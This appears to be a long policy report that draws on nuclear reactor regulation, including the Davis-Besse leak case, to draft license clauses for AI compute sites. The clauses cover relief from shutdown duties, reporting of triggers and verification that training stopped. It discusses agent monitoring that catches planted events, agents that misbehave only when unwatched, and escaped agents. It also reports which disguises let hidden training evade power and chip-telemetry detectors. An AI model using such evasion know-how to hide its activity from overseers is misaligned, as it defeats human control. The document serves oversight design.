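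Discretion has become rarer. The list has 20 entries for 2003, more than for the last six years combined. Better maintenance may explain part of the fall. Risk-informed completion times may explain another part, since an operator that can calculate a longer deadline for itself doesn't need to ask for discretion. In that case, operators still get extensions, but the public no longer gets a letter about each one.

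Some plants have several entries. Wolf Creek has had nine since 2007, three of them in 2013. When a problem recurs, the NRC can hold it against an operator that chose not to seek a permanent fix to its license.

### The fight over the one-hour rule

The industry has also tried to make crews need relief less often by changing the duty itself, specifically the hour that LCO 3.0.3 allows before a shutdown must begin. The hour appeared in the standard specifications of the 1980s "with no explanation", according to the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Use of Maintenance Rule Risk Assessments in TSTF-585* (2022). The NRC added the justification about coordinating with the grid in a 1987 letter.

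The 2021 draft of the proposal, TSTF-585, would have kept the one-hour limit but added a 24-hour alternative for a crew that had not planned the outage and had assessed and managed the risk. A reactor using the full 24 hours would have had to reach Mode 3 within 30 hours of the discovery and cold shutdown within 60, instead of 7 and 37. Mann argued that people make more mistakes when they rush. The draft was stricter in one respect, because a reactor that lost enough of its electrical distribution system for a function to fail would always have had to shut down, without the extra day.

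By October 2022 the NRC had sent three sets of comments, many of them about whether plants' maintenance-scheduling tools could support a decision about whether to keep running. The Technical Specifications Task Force replied that control rooms already keep a live risk model of the plant. When something breaks, operators at a typical plant can recalculate the risk in a minute or two. A green result means a minimal increase in risk, and a yellow result means they must take precautions.

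In November 2024 the two sides met again. The proposal now gave every crew six hours, and the task force planned to raise the limit on added risk during the 24 hours from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, provided the crew took precautions. Honcharik lists what the NRC wanted in return, including a fuller case that six hours was safe, a written record of each decision to keep running, and a possible cap on "instantaneous risk".

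A cap matters because the formula multiplies risk by time, so it allows a very dangerous condition if it is brief enough. A limit of 10⁻⁵ spread over one day permits a core damage frequency of about 3.7 × 10⁻³ a year, some 365 times the normal 10⁻⁵ in the earlier example.

A plant that loses all its instruments for detecting coolant leaks must enter LCO 3.0.3, but the risk models don't include those instruments. Everyone at the meeting regarded the condition as obviously low-risk, yet no crew could calculate its risk. The task force agreed to look for other criteria.

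The NRC approved the fifth revision on January 13, 2026, according to an updated edition of the *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025) from PWROG, the owners' group for pressurized-water reactors. The revision gives a crew six hours to assess the risk and take precautions. If the risk is acceptable and the outage was unplanned, the crew may wait up to 24 hours from the discovery before starting to shut down. Otherwise, it must start when the six hours end. The new terms bind a plant only once the NRC has amended the plant's license. Callaway's request for such an amendment became public on May 6, as the NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026) shows.

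The crew in the earlier example found both containment spray trains out of service at 14:00 on a Tuesday. Under the old clause, it had to begin shutting down by 15:00. Under the new one, it has until 20:00 to assess the risk and, if the assessment is favorable, until 14:00 on Wednesday to begin shutting down.

### Does relief weaken the duty?

The argument for relief is that a deadline is a guess made years in advance. If it expires an hour before a repair is finished, enforcing it puts the plant through a shutdown, which carries its own risks, and then a restart, with no benefit to the public. Relief probably also keeps operators honest, because a crew that cannot lawfully ask for another day has a stronger reason to decide that a doubtful pump was operable all along.

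However, an operator that expects relief can plan around it by keeping fewer spare parts and starting repairs later. Its request always comes when the regulator has only hours to decide before a large plant stops. Relief can also accumulate in steps, until a duty to start shutting down within an hour becomes an amended license that permits the condition. One reason Mann gave for the 24 hours was that an operator could use them to ask the NRC for discretion, which it could hardly do in one hour. The NRC can then grant discretion to cover the time it needs to process a license amendment.

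The NRC's case-by-case discretion stands up fairly well to this criticism. Each grant is short and public, the operator bears the burden of proof, and at Summer the operator was later penalized for the cause. Standing relief is more worrying. Once a plant adopts the new LCO 3.0.3, its crew can take the extra day on its own assessment, without calling the NRC or having a letter published. Pham's decision not to cite certain reporting violations goes further, since it covers all operators at once and none of them has to make a case for it.

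A compute license needs less relief from its shutdown conditions than a reactor license, because pausing a training run endangers nobody. The operator still loses money, but the NRC does not accept "operational expediency" as a reason for relief, and a compute regulator shouldn't either. Relief could still be justified when a shutdown would put customers who depend on a model at risk, or when a shutdown condition has technically been met but the protection still works.

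A reactor operator has to ask for relief before it shuts down, because it wants to avoid the shutdown. The example site can instead pause first and then ask for permission to resume early. The regulator can then take a few hours to decide while nothing runs unprotected.

### A substitute for the risk formula

The NRC's formula requires an accident frequency, and there is no agreed figure for AI. A regulator could ask experts to estimate the chance that a run with weakened monitoring ends in disaster, but their estimates would probably differ enormously, and the operator would cite the lowest. The relief clause would then reopen the dispute over how dangerous the model is, which the trigger was meant to settle in advance.

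The form of the calculation can survive without the frequency. What the NRC really compares is the extra risk of this outage and the extra risk it already tolerates from routine maintenance. A compute regulator can make the same comparison in units that it can count:

Added exposure = (share of planted events missed now − share normally missed) × accelerators running agents × hours

Suppose 40,000 accelerators at the example site run agents, and monitoring that normally misses 5 planted events in 100 now misses 20. Each hour then adds 0.15 × 40,000 = 6,000 more accelerator-hours of unwatched work than usual. Clause 3 allows four hours of repair time in any 30 days, even if monitoring has failed completely, which permits 0.95 × 40,000 × 4 = 152,000 extra accelerator-hours of unwatched work. The site could therefore run with the weakened monitor for about 25 hours before it exceeded the amount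 the license already accepts. That period consists of the first hour, which clause 3 allows for repair, and about a day of relief.

If the operator halved the number of agents, it could run for twice as long. This gives the operator a reason to reduce the hazard, which an argument about probabilities would not.

The measure has two serious weaknesses. It counts unwatched hours and treats them all as equally dangerous, although an agent that misbehaves only when it can avoid detection would do its damage in exactly those hours. Like the NRC's formula, it also lets a short duration offset high severity, so it would allow a brief period with no monitoring at all. The remedy is a limit on severity at any moment, which the NRC asked for in 2024. If monitoring catches fewer than 80% of planted events, for example, the site should get no relief.

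The operator's case for continuing to run should also never rest on the exposure figure alone. Compensatory measures at a computing site can be physical and easy to inspect. The operator can cut the affected agents off from every outside network, take away the tools they don't need, and have staff review their actions as they happen. A poorly monitored agent is much less dangerous without an outside connection, whatever its intentions, as long as the isolation holds. The regulator should ask for these steps first and use the exposure figure only to limit how long they may substitute for the real protection.

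It should also ask whether other sites have the same fault. The NRC makes operators consider whether a failure could affect similar equipment. A bad update to shared monitoring software could lead twenty sites to ask to keep running on the same morning, and granting those requests one by one would hide the size of the problem.

### The relief clause

The clause for the example site gives the operator a narrow emergency power to act alone, modeled on section 50.54(x), and leaves everything else to the regulator. The operator could use this power if a hospital still relied on a model when the 24 hours for moving customers ran out. The regulator may grant relief only for weakened monitoring or an overdue capability test, because in both cases the barriers may still be intact. An escaped agent or stolen weights correspond to a breached safety limit, for which the NRC never grants discretion.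 If a run needs more computation, clause 2 allows a higher limit, authorized in writing. The figures are illustrative, like those in the earlier clauses.

> Clause 4. (a) In an emergency, the senior person on shift may delay cutting off a model that customers are using, if the delay is immediately needed to protect life and no step that complies with clause 3 would protect it in time. The delay shall be as short as possible. This paragraph never permits training or testing to continue.
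>
> (b) The regulator may allow the operator to resume paused runs for up to 24 hours while monitoring is below the standard in clause 2, or while a capability test is overdue. One official named in advance decides, and a second with technical expertise must agree. The regulator may extend the period once, by up to 24 hours, and may end it at any time.
>
> (c) The operator must show that it did not plan the outage and could not reasonably have avoided it, that it understands the cause, that it will very probably finish the repair or test in the time requested, and that the affected agents have no outside connection. If monitoring is weakened, it must still detect at least 80 of 100 planted events. The added exposure from all monitoring outages in the last 30 days, including the period requested, may not exceed that of four hours without any monitoring.
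>
> (d) The regulator may not grant relief if an agent is outside its environment, if weights have been opened, copied or moved without authorization, if a safeguard is missing, or while the system for stopping jobs is out of service.
>
> (e) A request does not suspend any deadline, and runs stay paused until the regulator has agreed. Relief does not excuse a violation that made it necessary.
>
> (f) Within two working days of a decision or a withdrawal, the regulator shall publish the request, the outcome and the reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. The operator shall publish each use of paragraph (a) within the same time.

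## Getting the operator to report the trigger

Every deadline in clause 3 runs from the declaration, which is the operator's recorded decision that a trigger has occurred. If nobody at the example site declares a trigger, no deadline starts to run and the shutdown duty has no effect. This can happen because staff never look for the trigger, or because they find it and don't report it.

### What makes a reactor operator look and tell

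US reactor rules make operators look for faults through the scheduled tests described earlier, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant. These resident inspectors can check only a sample of what goes on. A plant's staff typically write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Inspectors concentrate on the equipment that matters most to safety.

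Other rules discourage silence:

- Section 50.72 requires telephone notices, including the one due within four hours of starting a required shutdown. An operator has one hour to report an emergency departure from its license and eight to report a seriously degraded safety barrier. As an event unfolds, it must also immediately report worsening conditions and any plant behavior that it does not understand (eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*).
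- Section 50.73 requires a written report within 60 days, as the NRC explains.
- Section 50.9 requires the information that operators give the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Under section 50.5, the NRC can also act against individuals who deliberately cause a violation.
- Section 50.7 forbids an employer to punish workers for raising safety concerns with the NRC or with the employer itself. A worker who suffers for doing so has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

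The people at a reactor's controls hold personal licenses, so they can lose their careers as well as their jobs. Outsiders also learn of the notices. Lochbaum (2013) wrote in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2* that the NRC staffs its response center around the clock and posts new notices online every working day.

### What the NRC relaxed in 2026

In 2022 the NRC's staff recommended keeping five kinds of non-emergency notice and eliminating six, although the Nuclear Energy Institute had petitioned to drop them all. In a memorandum of February 10, 2026, Pham gave operators some of that relief early by promising not to cite them for missing five kinds of notice. Inspectors do not have to record when they decline to cite an operator under the memorandum. It was due to expire on November 23, 2026, or earlier if new rules replaced it.

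The notice of a required shutdown is not among the five. The NRC also repeated this notice requirement in Part 53, its new licensing framework, with the same four-hour deadline (Code of Federal Regulations).

One of the five, however, covers any event that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job. An operator may have to give that notice before it decides whether to shut down, whereas the shutdown notice reveals only triggers the operator has already acted on. The NRC has therefore relaxed enforcement of a notice that could expose a trigger the operator ignored. Its staff concluded that dropping such notices would save money without harming safety. In 2021 the commissioners had said that the change must not shift the work of gathering this information to resident inspectors, and that the staff should abandon the change if it would leave the agency knowing too little about events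 at plants.

The NRC is also pursuing risk-informed oversight, a reform separate from its July 2026 licensing proposal, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The licensing proposal would let operators use risk models to justify more plant changes without prior approval, so inspectors would have to catch any bad changes afterwards.

### The leak at Davis-Besse

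Tests, inspectors and reporting rules all failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Its license forbade any leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary in Modes 1 to 4 and required the operator, FirstEnergy, to shut the plant down within 36 hours if it found such a leak.

The boundary includes the lid of the reactor vessel, a steel cap about six inches thick. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles passed through it. The cooling water contained boric acid, which can eat through this kind of steel if it leaks and stays wet.

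During a refueling shutdown in April 2000, staff found rust-colored boric acid on the lid and cleaned off only part of it. NRC's penalty letter, *EA-05-071* (2005), cites a work log entry that the cleaning was done "without deviation" and another record that staff had removed the deposits and seen no damage. Staff could reach the lid only through small openings, which, according to a warning in a 1996 plant document, allowed them to inspect just 50 to 60% of it. GAO found that for over a decade FirstEnergy had put off a modification to improve access, mainly because of its cost.

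The plant restarted on May 18, 2000, although signs of a leak had been building up for some time:

- Before 1998 the air coolers in the reactor building seldom needed cleaning. Staff cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Boric acid clogged the building's radiation monitors hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, and their filters collected rust.
- After a repair in 1999, the plant was losing 0.15 to 0.25 gallons of coolant a minute to unidentified leaks, compared with about 0.06 or less in earlier years.

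The license limited unidentified leakage to one gallon a minute, so the last of these signs caused little concern. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the worst corrosion had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that limit. The crew could not directly observe one of the license's triggers while the reactor was running, and another was set far too high to catch the leak.

The resident inspectors knew about the signs but didn't understand what they meant. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of them photographs of the rusty deposits in 2000. The inspector did not remember the photographs and told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. Nobody reported the signs to a specialist who might have recognized the danger.

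### The order that the NRC did not issue

In 2001 another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. That August the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC later found that the company had written in its replies that it had seen no evidence of nozzle leakage, without disclosing that boric acid had kept staff from inspecting all the nozzles.

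The NRC's staff already suspected a leak at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But the staff believed they needed proof of a leak to order the plant shut down for violating its license, and nobody could get that proof without shutting it down, which GAO called a Catch-22.

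The staff instead drafted an order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist, and sent it to the commissioners on November 21. FirstEnergy then offered to shut down by February 16 and take precautions until then, such as running the reactor seven degrees cooler. One NRC official regarded the precautions as "window dressing," but the agency accepted the offer and dropped the order.

The NRC estimated that the seven-week delay added a 1 in 200,000 chance of damage to the reactor core. This was ten times its guideline for relaxing technical specifications, and the true figure was higher because the estimate left out corrosion of the lid.

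The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy money, and that it had informally required absolute proof before shutting a plant down. The commissioners rejected both findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be the type and size they had predicted. He also insisted that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. GAO found no records that could settle whether money drove the decision.

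Meserve was right that the staff did not know about the corrosion, but that was partly because the company had misinformed them. The risk of being misinformed is a serious weakness in any decision that a regulator bases on facts from the operator.

In early March 2002, a nozzle in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel tipped sideways during repairs. Acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel around it, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining that was not designed to hold the pressure. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that workers found the cavity by chance. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the fuel would probably have melted.

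### The penalties

The NRC concluded that FirstEnergy had violated the leakage ban for 21 months and had willfully kept false records and sent the agency false information. In April 2005 it proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest at the time (NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005)). The fine included $5 million for running the reactor with the leak, out of a legal maximum of about $75 million. It also included $110,000 for the false records and $120,000 for the false information.

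In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay another $28 million in a deal that deferred prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported that prosecutors said the company could not legally pass either fine on to its customers.

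Prosecutors also won convictions against two former employees for concealing facts and making false statements. Both received probation, with fines of $7,500 and $4,500, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). A jury acquitted a third man. One of the convicted men accepted a five-year ban from NRC-licensed work. The agency's licensing board set aside the other's ban because the NRC had not shown that he knew his information was false.

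The fines were small compared with the two-year shutdown, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. GAO's figures for an ordinary refueling in 2000 imply that replacement power cost the company about $550,000 a day, while the highest fine for a day's violation was $120,000. FirstEnergy lost more than it gained by staying silent because the damage was to its own reactor. An AI company might not bear such a loss, because an escaped agent may harm someone else.

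### Starting the clock from the evidence

FirstEnergy never recorded finding a leak through the pressure boundary, so by its own account the 36-hour clock never started. Any clock that starts at discovery has this weakness. For defects in a plant under construction, the NRC defines discovery as the completion of the documents that first identify the problem (eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*), so staff can postpone discovery by delaying the paperwork.

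A compute license should instead give staff a fixed time to explain each warning sign and require them to treat the trigger as having occurred if they cannot. At the example site, the signs might include a gap in the access logs, unexplained outgoing traffic or a monitoring program that keeps restarting. Clause 2 already allows 30 minutes for high-priority alerts about escaped agents, and other signs could have four hours. This rule will cause some halts over harmless faults, but the operator can reduce the number of these halts by keeping better logs.

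### Who would do these jobs at a computing site

| Job | At a reactor | At the example site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch from inside | Resident inspectors | The regulator's own staff | Few people have the expertise |
| Check independently | Outside assessors, when the NRC requires them | An auditor the regulator approves | The operator pays |
| Declare the trigger | A licensed senior operator | A named officer on each shift | No professional license exists |
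| Speak up | Workers protected by section 50.7 | Workers protected by the compute license | Reports may contain trade secrets |

An inspector at the example site would need to know enough to tell what an odd log entry might mean. The regulator would also have to keep the post filled. The region responsible for Davis-Besse had staff vacancies in the years before the discovery, and the NRC later set a goal of filling resident inspector posts at least 90% of the time.

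The NRC has also used outside assessors. When it let Davis-Besse restart in 2004, it required FirstEnergy to hire an outside organization to assess the plant every year for five years. The NRC says it reviewed 20 independent assessments before it was satisfied in 2009. A yearly review suits a slow problem such as a company's attitude to safety, but it would catch a hidden escape months too late. An auditor at the example site should therefore receive copies of the alerts as they arrive.

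Any auditor that wants its contract renewed, including one hired under the White House Accord, has a reason to be lenient with the client, so a license should require the operator to get the regulator's consent before replacing its auditor. The license should also require the auditor to report a suspected trigger directly to the regulator. The state reporting laws cannot substitute for this because they usually allow days to report.

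The person who declares the trigger probably has the most important role. If one person on each shift could declare a trigger without asking a manager, an early warning like the one OpenAI's leaders missed before the Hugging Face break-in would be more likely to stop the runs. The regulator could approve these officers by name and bar those who deliberately hide a trigger. It should not punish honest mistakes, because staff who fear punishment for a wrong call may avoid looking for triggers.

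### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has ignored a warning. In October 2026, a public dispute arose over whether they can safely tell outsiders about it, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why the researchers were fired, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter,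 the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may legitimately protect some secrets, and an employee who shares them carelessly could help a thief. But a company could also use a vague confidentiality policy to punish someone for an unwelcome report, and colleagues who cannot tell which happened may keep quiet.

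California's SB 53 would help only some employees in such a dispute. It protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator.

A license could make these disputes easier to settle by naming the people to whom staff may always report, including the auditor, and by giving staff a secure channel for doing so. The operator could still discipline someone who sent the same material to a journalist or a rival. US nuclear law also has a workable burden of proof. A worker must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

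Legal protection alone does not create trust. Section 50.7 was in force at Davis-Besse, yet GAO reported several weaknesses in the plant's program for letting workers raise concerns without fear. In 2005 FirstEnergy settled a separate employee-protection case there by agreeing to train contractors' staff on raising safety concerns (NRC's *EA-04-224*).

### What silence is worth

Suppose an agent escapes at the example site and the regulator takes 14 days to permit a restart. Halting the frontier training run for that long costs about $50 million, at the prices used earlier. Suppose a rival also wins $150 million of business in that time that would otherwise have gone to the operator. Declaring the trigger then costs the operator about $200 million.

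If the operator says nothing and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If somebody does find out, it pays a fine and has to halt anyway. Silence therefore stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds this figure:

Break-even chance = cost of the halt ÷ (cost of the halt + fine)

With a fine of $500 million, the break-even chance is 200 ÷ 700, or about 29%. The table shows how it changes with the fine:

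| Fine for silence | Break-even, training loss only ($50 million) | Break-even, with the rival's gain ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum per violation | 98% | 99.5% |
| $100 million | 33% | 67% |
| $500 million | 9% | 29% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 17% |

Several weak checks together can reach a 29% chance of exposing the event. If the auditor, an employee and an outside victim each had an independent 15% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. If all three relied on logs that the operator could edit, the combined chance could be little better than 15%. The NRC relied heavily on what the company told it at Davis-Besse.

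A faster decision on restarting also reduces what the operator loses by reporting the trigger. If the regulator took 3 days instead of 14 and the operator's losses shrank in proportion, the halt would cost about $43 million and the break-even chance at the same fine would fall to 8%. Achieving the same effect with a 14-day halt would require a fine of about $2.3 billion. The regulator can keep enough staff to decide quickly, but it should not approve an unsafe restart to save time.

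The value of a rival's lead is the least reliable number in this calculation. If a two-week delay cost the operator $2 billion in business, the break-even chance would be about 80%, and even a $500 million fine would probably not deter it. The regulator would then need to threaten the license itself. The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although a few people on one shift may decide whether to speak. They gain much less from silence than the company does, so the risk of a personal ban may influence them more than any corporate fine.

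The regulator should fine an operator for hiding a trigger, but not for a trigger the operator declares on time. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's own fines for false information were a small fraction of its fine for the leak. A regulator that depends on being told the truth should make the fines for false information the larger ones.

### The reporting clause

The clause for the example site requires notice within one hour, instead of the four hours allowed for reactors, because most of the site's shutdown deadlines are measured in minutes. The operator can report brief monitoring faults in a weekly list so that urgent calls are not lost among them. A license cannot create a $500 million fine on its own, so the law behind it would have to authorize one. The figures are again illustrative.

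> Clause 5. (a) A declaring officer approved by the regulator shall be on duty at all times. The officer shall declare a trigger within 15 minutes of having evidence that it has probably occurred. If staff cannot explain a warning sign listed in the annex within four hours of its first appearing in any log or message, the officer shall declare the trigger it indicates. The 30-minute limit in clause 2(b) applies to high-priority alerts. No manager may forbid, delay or reverse a declaration. If a declaration is late, the deadlines in clause 3 count from when it was due.
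>
> (b) The operator shall telephone the regulator within one hour of a declaration, and again when it reaches the required end state, if conditions worsen, or if it learns that an earlier statement was wrong. It may instead report a monitoring fault in a weekly list if it repairs the fault within the hour that clause 3 allows. It shall send a written report on the cause within 30 days. If it withdraws a declaration, it shall send its evidence to the regulator and the auditor.
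>
> (c) The operator shall record every alert and warning sign, who assessed it, when, what they decided and why, including each decision not to declare. It shall send a copy to the auditor at once, in a form that the operator cannot alter, and keep the record for five years.
>
> (d) The regulator shall approve the auditor, and the operator may not replace the auditor without the regulator's consent. The auditor shall tell the regulator within 24 hours if it suspects an undeclared trigger.
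>
> (e) Anyone who works at the site, including a contractor, may report a concern to a declaring officer, the auditor or the regulator through a secure channel, despite any confidentiality agreement. The operator may not punish anyone for doing so. If such a report contributed to a dismissal or other penalty, the operator must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.
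>
> (f) An operator that knowingly hides a trigger or gives false information about one is liable to a fine of up to $500 million and the loss of its license. The regulator may bar any person who does so deliberately from licensed sites for five years. An operator that declares a trigger on time shall not be fined for the trigger, but remains liable for any violation that caused it.

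## Checking that the machines stopped

Clause 5 obliges the operator of the example site to telephone the regulator when it reaches the required end state. The regulator then needs a way to check what it hears. Depending on the end state, the operator may be claiming that:

- the site is off;
- the site is on but is not training;
- a particular run has stopped, and nobody is continuing it anywhere else.

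A regulator can come close to proving that a site is off by reading its electricity meters. Establishing whether a busy site is training a model is harder, because serving customers uses the same accelerators and much of the same power. Showing that a training run has not moved elsewhere is hardest, because it could be at a site the regulator may not know about.

Most research on these checks assumes a treaty between rival states that distrust each other's hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists domestic regulation, where adversaries are less capable, among the topics that still need work. A national regulator has an easier job in some ways, because it can enter the building and prosecute anyone who lies to it.

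| Method | What it measures | What it misses | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling data | Energy use and, with a fast meter, its pattern | What the energy is for | Meters are standard; researchers have tested pattern detection only on simulated sites |
| On-site inspection | Switches, cables, seals and racks | Software, and anything between visits | Routine in other industries |
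| Network measurement | Traffic between machines and out of the site | Work that needs little traffic; disks that people carry out | Small prototypes |
| Signed logs from chips | What each chip reports having run | Chips without the feature | Mostly designs |
| Classification from chip readings | Whether activity resembles training | Forged readings and some disguises | Tests on real chips, up to eight at a time |
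| Re-running samples | Whether declared work really ran | Undeclared work | Research prototypes |

### Why a reactor is easier to check

When a reactor's chain reaction stops, instruments around the vessel record a steep fall in the number of neutrons. Heat output drops to a few percent of full power within minutes, leaving only decay heat. The plant also stops supplying electricity, which the grid operator can see without asking the crew. A crew would have to falsify several independent measurements to make a running reactor look stopped.

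The crew also cannot move the chain reaction to another reactor, because it happens in one set of fuel inside one vessel. Another power station may replace the lost electricity, but the shutdown still removes the hazard at the first plant.

An accelerator's heat is weak evidence of what it is doing, since training a model and answering customers' queries can produce the same amount. A paused training run also remains as files, so anyone with its latest checkpoint, the training software and data, and enough accelerators can continue it.

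### Whether the site is off

Clause 3 requires the operator to power down the accelerators if it cannot reach or confirm a milder end state. The racks' power draw should then fall almost to zero. The meters have to cover generators and batteries as well as the grid supply. Cooling data provide a cross-check, because nearly all the electricity an accelerator uses becomes heat. An operator who falsified the power readings would also have to falsify the flow and temperature readings for the cooling water.

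An inspector can open the circuit breakers, lock them and attach seals, but the site still has to be monitored between visits. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, proposes continuously watching the perimeter, the cabling of the monitoring equipment and everyone who enters or leaves, and inspecting other parts at random.

The license also has to say how much power a halted site may keep using. Suppose the example site may draw 10% of its normal load, 15 megawatts, for storage, networking, cooling and logs. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 15 megawatts could run 10,000 accelerators, which together would perform

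10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 = 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day.

At 15 megawatts, a 10²⁶ run would take about 290 days, compared with 29 days with all 100,000 accelerators. But a run that was 95% complete when it stopped could be finished in about two weeks. An escaped agent might need only a handful of accelerators, too few to notice in the power draw of a site that normally uses 150 megawatts.

The regulator should therefore start from the amount of hidden computation it could accept. If that is 10²⁴ operations, 1% of the run, the load limits work out as follows:

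| Load allowed | Accelerators it could run | Operations a day | Days to reach 10²⁴ | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.9 | 290 |
| 4.5 MW | 3,000 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 9.6 | 960 |
| 1.5 MW | 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²² | 29 | 2,900 |

The table assumes a fixed amount of energy per operation, but the amount varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a range of 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia accelerator. The energy varied mainly because numbers with fewer bits take less energy to multiply. Halving the times in the table would leave some margin for this. Power data alone could then be enough to check a halt of about a day at 15 megawatts, or about two weeks at 1.5 megawatts.

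An idle A100 still drew between 63 and 96 watts, and Nvidia rates the chip at 400 watts. If the accelerators at the example site idled at the same fraction of full load, all 100,000 would need at least 24 megawatts, so a 15-megawatt limit would force the operator to switch many of them off. Switching chips off is also easier to verify than idling them. After allowing for meter error, Kimpson and colleagues put the uncertainty in one chip's idle draw at 41 watts. Over 100,000 chips that comes to 4 megawatts, which the operator could use for hidden work while the total still looked like idling.

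A license should require operators to meter the accelerator racks separately from the logging, storage and cooling systems, which need power throughout a shutdown. The license can then limit the racks' load during a shutdown to 1.5 megawatts or less without endangering those other systems.

### Whether a busy site is training

Several of the end states in clause 3 let customers stay connected. Stopping all training at the example site frees 60,000 accelerators and should cut the load from 150 megawatts to 60. The other 40,000 keep serving customers. If the operator secretly trained on some of those 40,000, the site could still draw the 60 megawatts the regulator expected.

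Total energy is weak evidence in this case, because an operator can run its declared work with less energy than usual and use the difference for something else. Kimpson and colleagues built two workloads on A100s that used the same energy, one honest and one hiding extra work equal to 41% of what the chip could do at full speed. They calculated a worst case of 116%, which exceeds 100% because the hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. Further checks and assumptions lowered the worst case to 5.9%. One of those checks uses the chip's clock speed, and no method of reading it without trusting the operator is ready for use.

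The pattern of power use also indicates whether a site is training models or serving them. In training, thousands of accelerators compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Serving doesn't produce this rhythm. Hourly electricity readings would miss these swings, but *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that even in hourly data, training resembles a fairly steady industrial load, while serving varies with customers' requests.

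*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The software needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Since a day contains 288 five-minute periods, a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day at that rate. Combining a whole day's readings cuts this to about one false alarm in a thousand days.

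They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only large, irregular changes in the amount of work per step had much effect. The best version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but it nearly doubled the computation needed to train a small model to the same standard, and the full-day test still caught 87% of such runs.

Nobody has shown that these results hold at a real data center. Other regular workloads, such as processing a large batch of documents, could trigger false alarms. A battery between the accelerators and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, although the regulator could meter the battery too. The simulated innocent site ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs on a tenth of its computing power. The method therefore tests for one dominant run, but clause 3 sometimes requires all training to stop.

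#### Readings from individual chips

A sensor close to a chip provides more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even without earlier examples of them.

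The exception mixed serving with fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. The software detected this 48 to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule that checks for a brief dip in power. Inspectors could not easily put probes on 100,000 accelerators, but they could move a few hundred probes between randomly chosen racks.

Chips also report their own power, temperature, memory use and similar readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine such readings from nine Nvidia chip models to build a classifier that detects training with 98.2% accuracy. When attackers had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a disguise absent from its training data, it detected 43 to 87% of their runs. The detection rate was at least 99.6% when training was spread over several chips.

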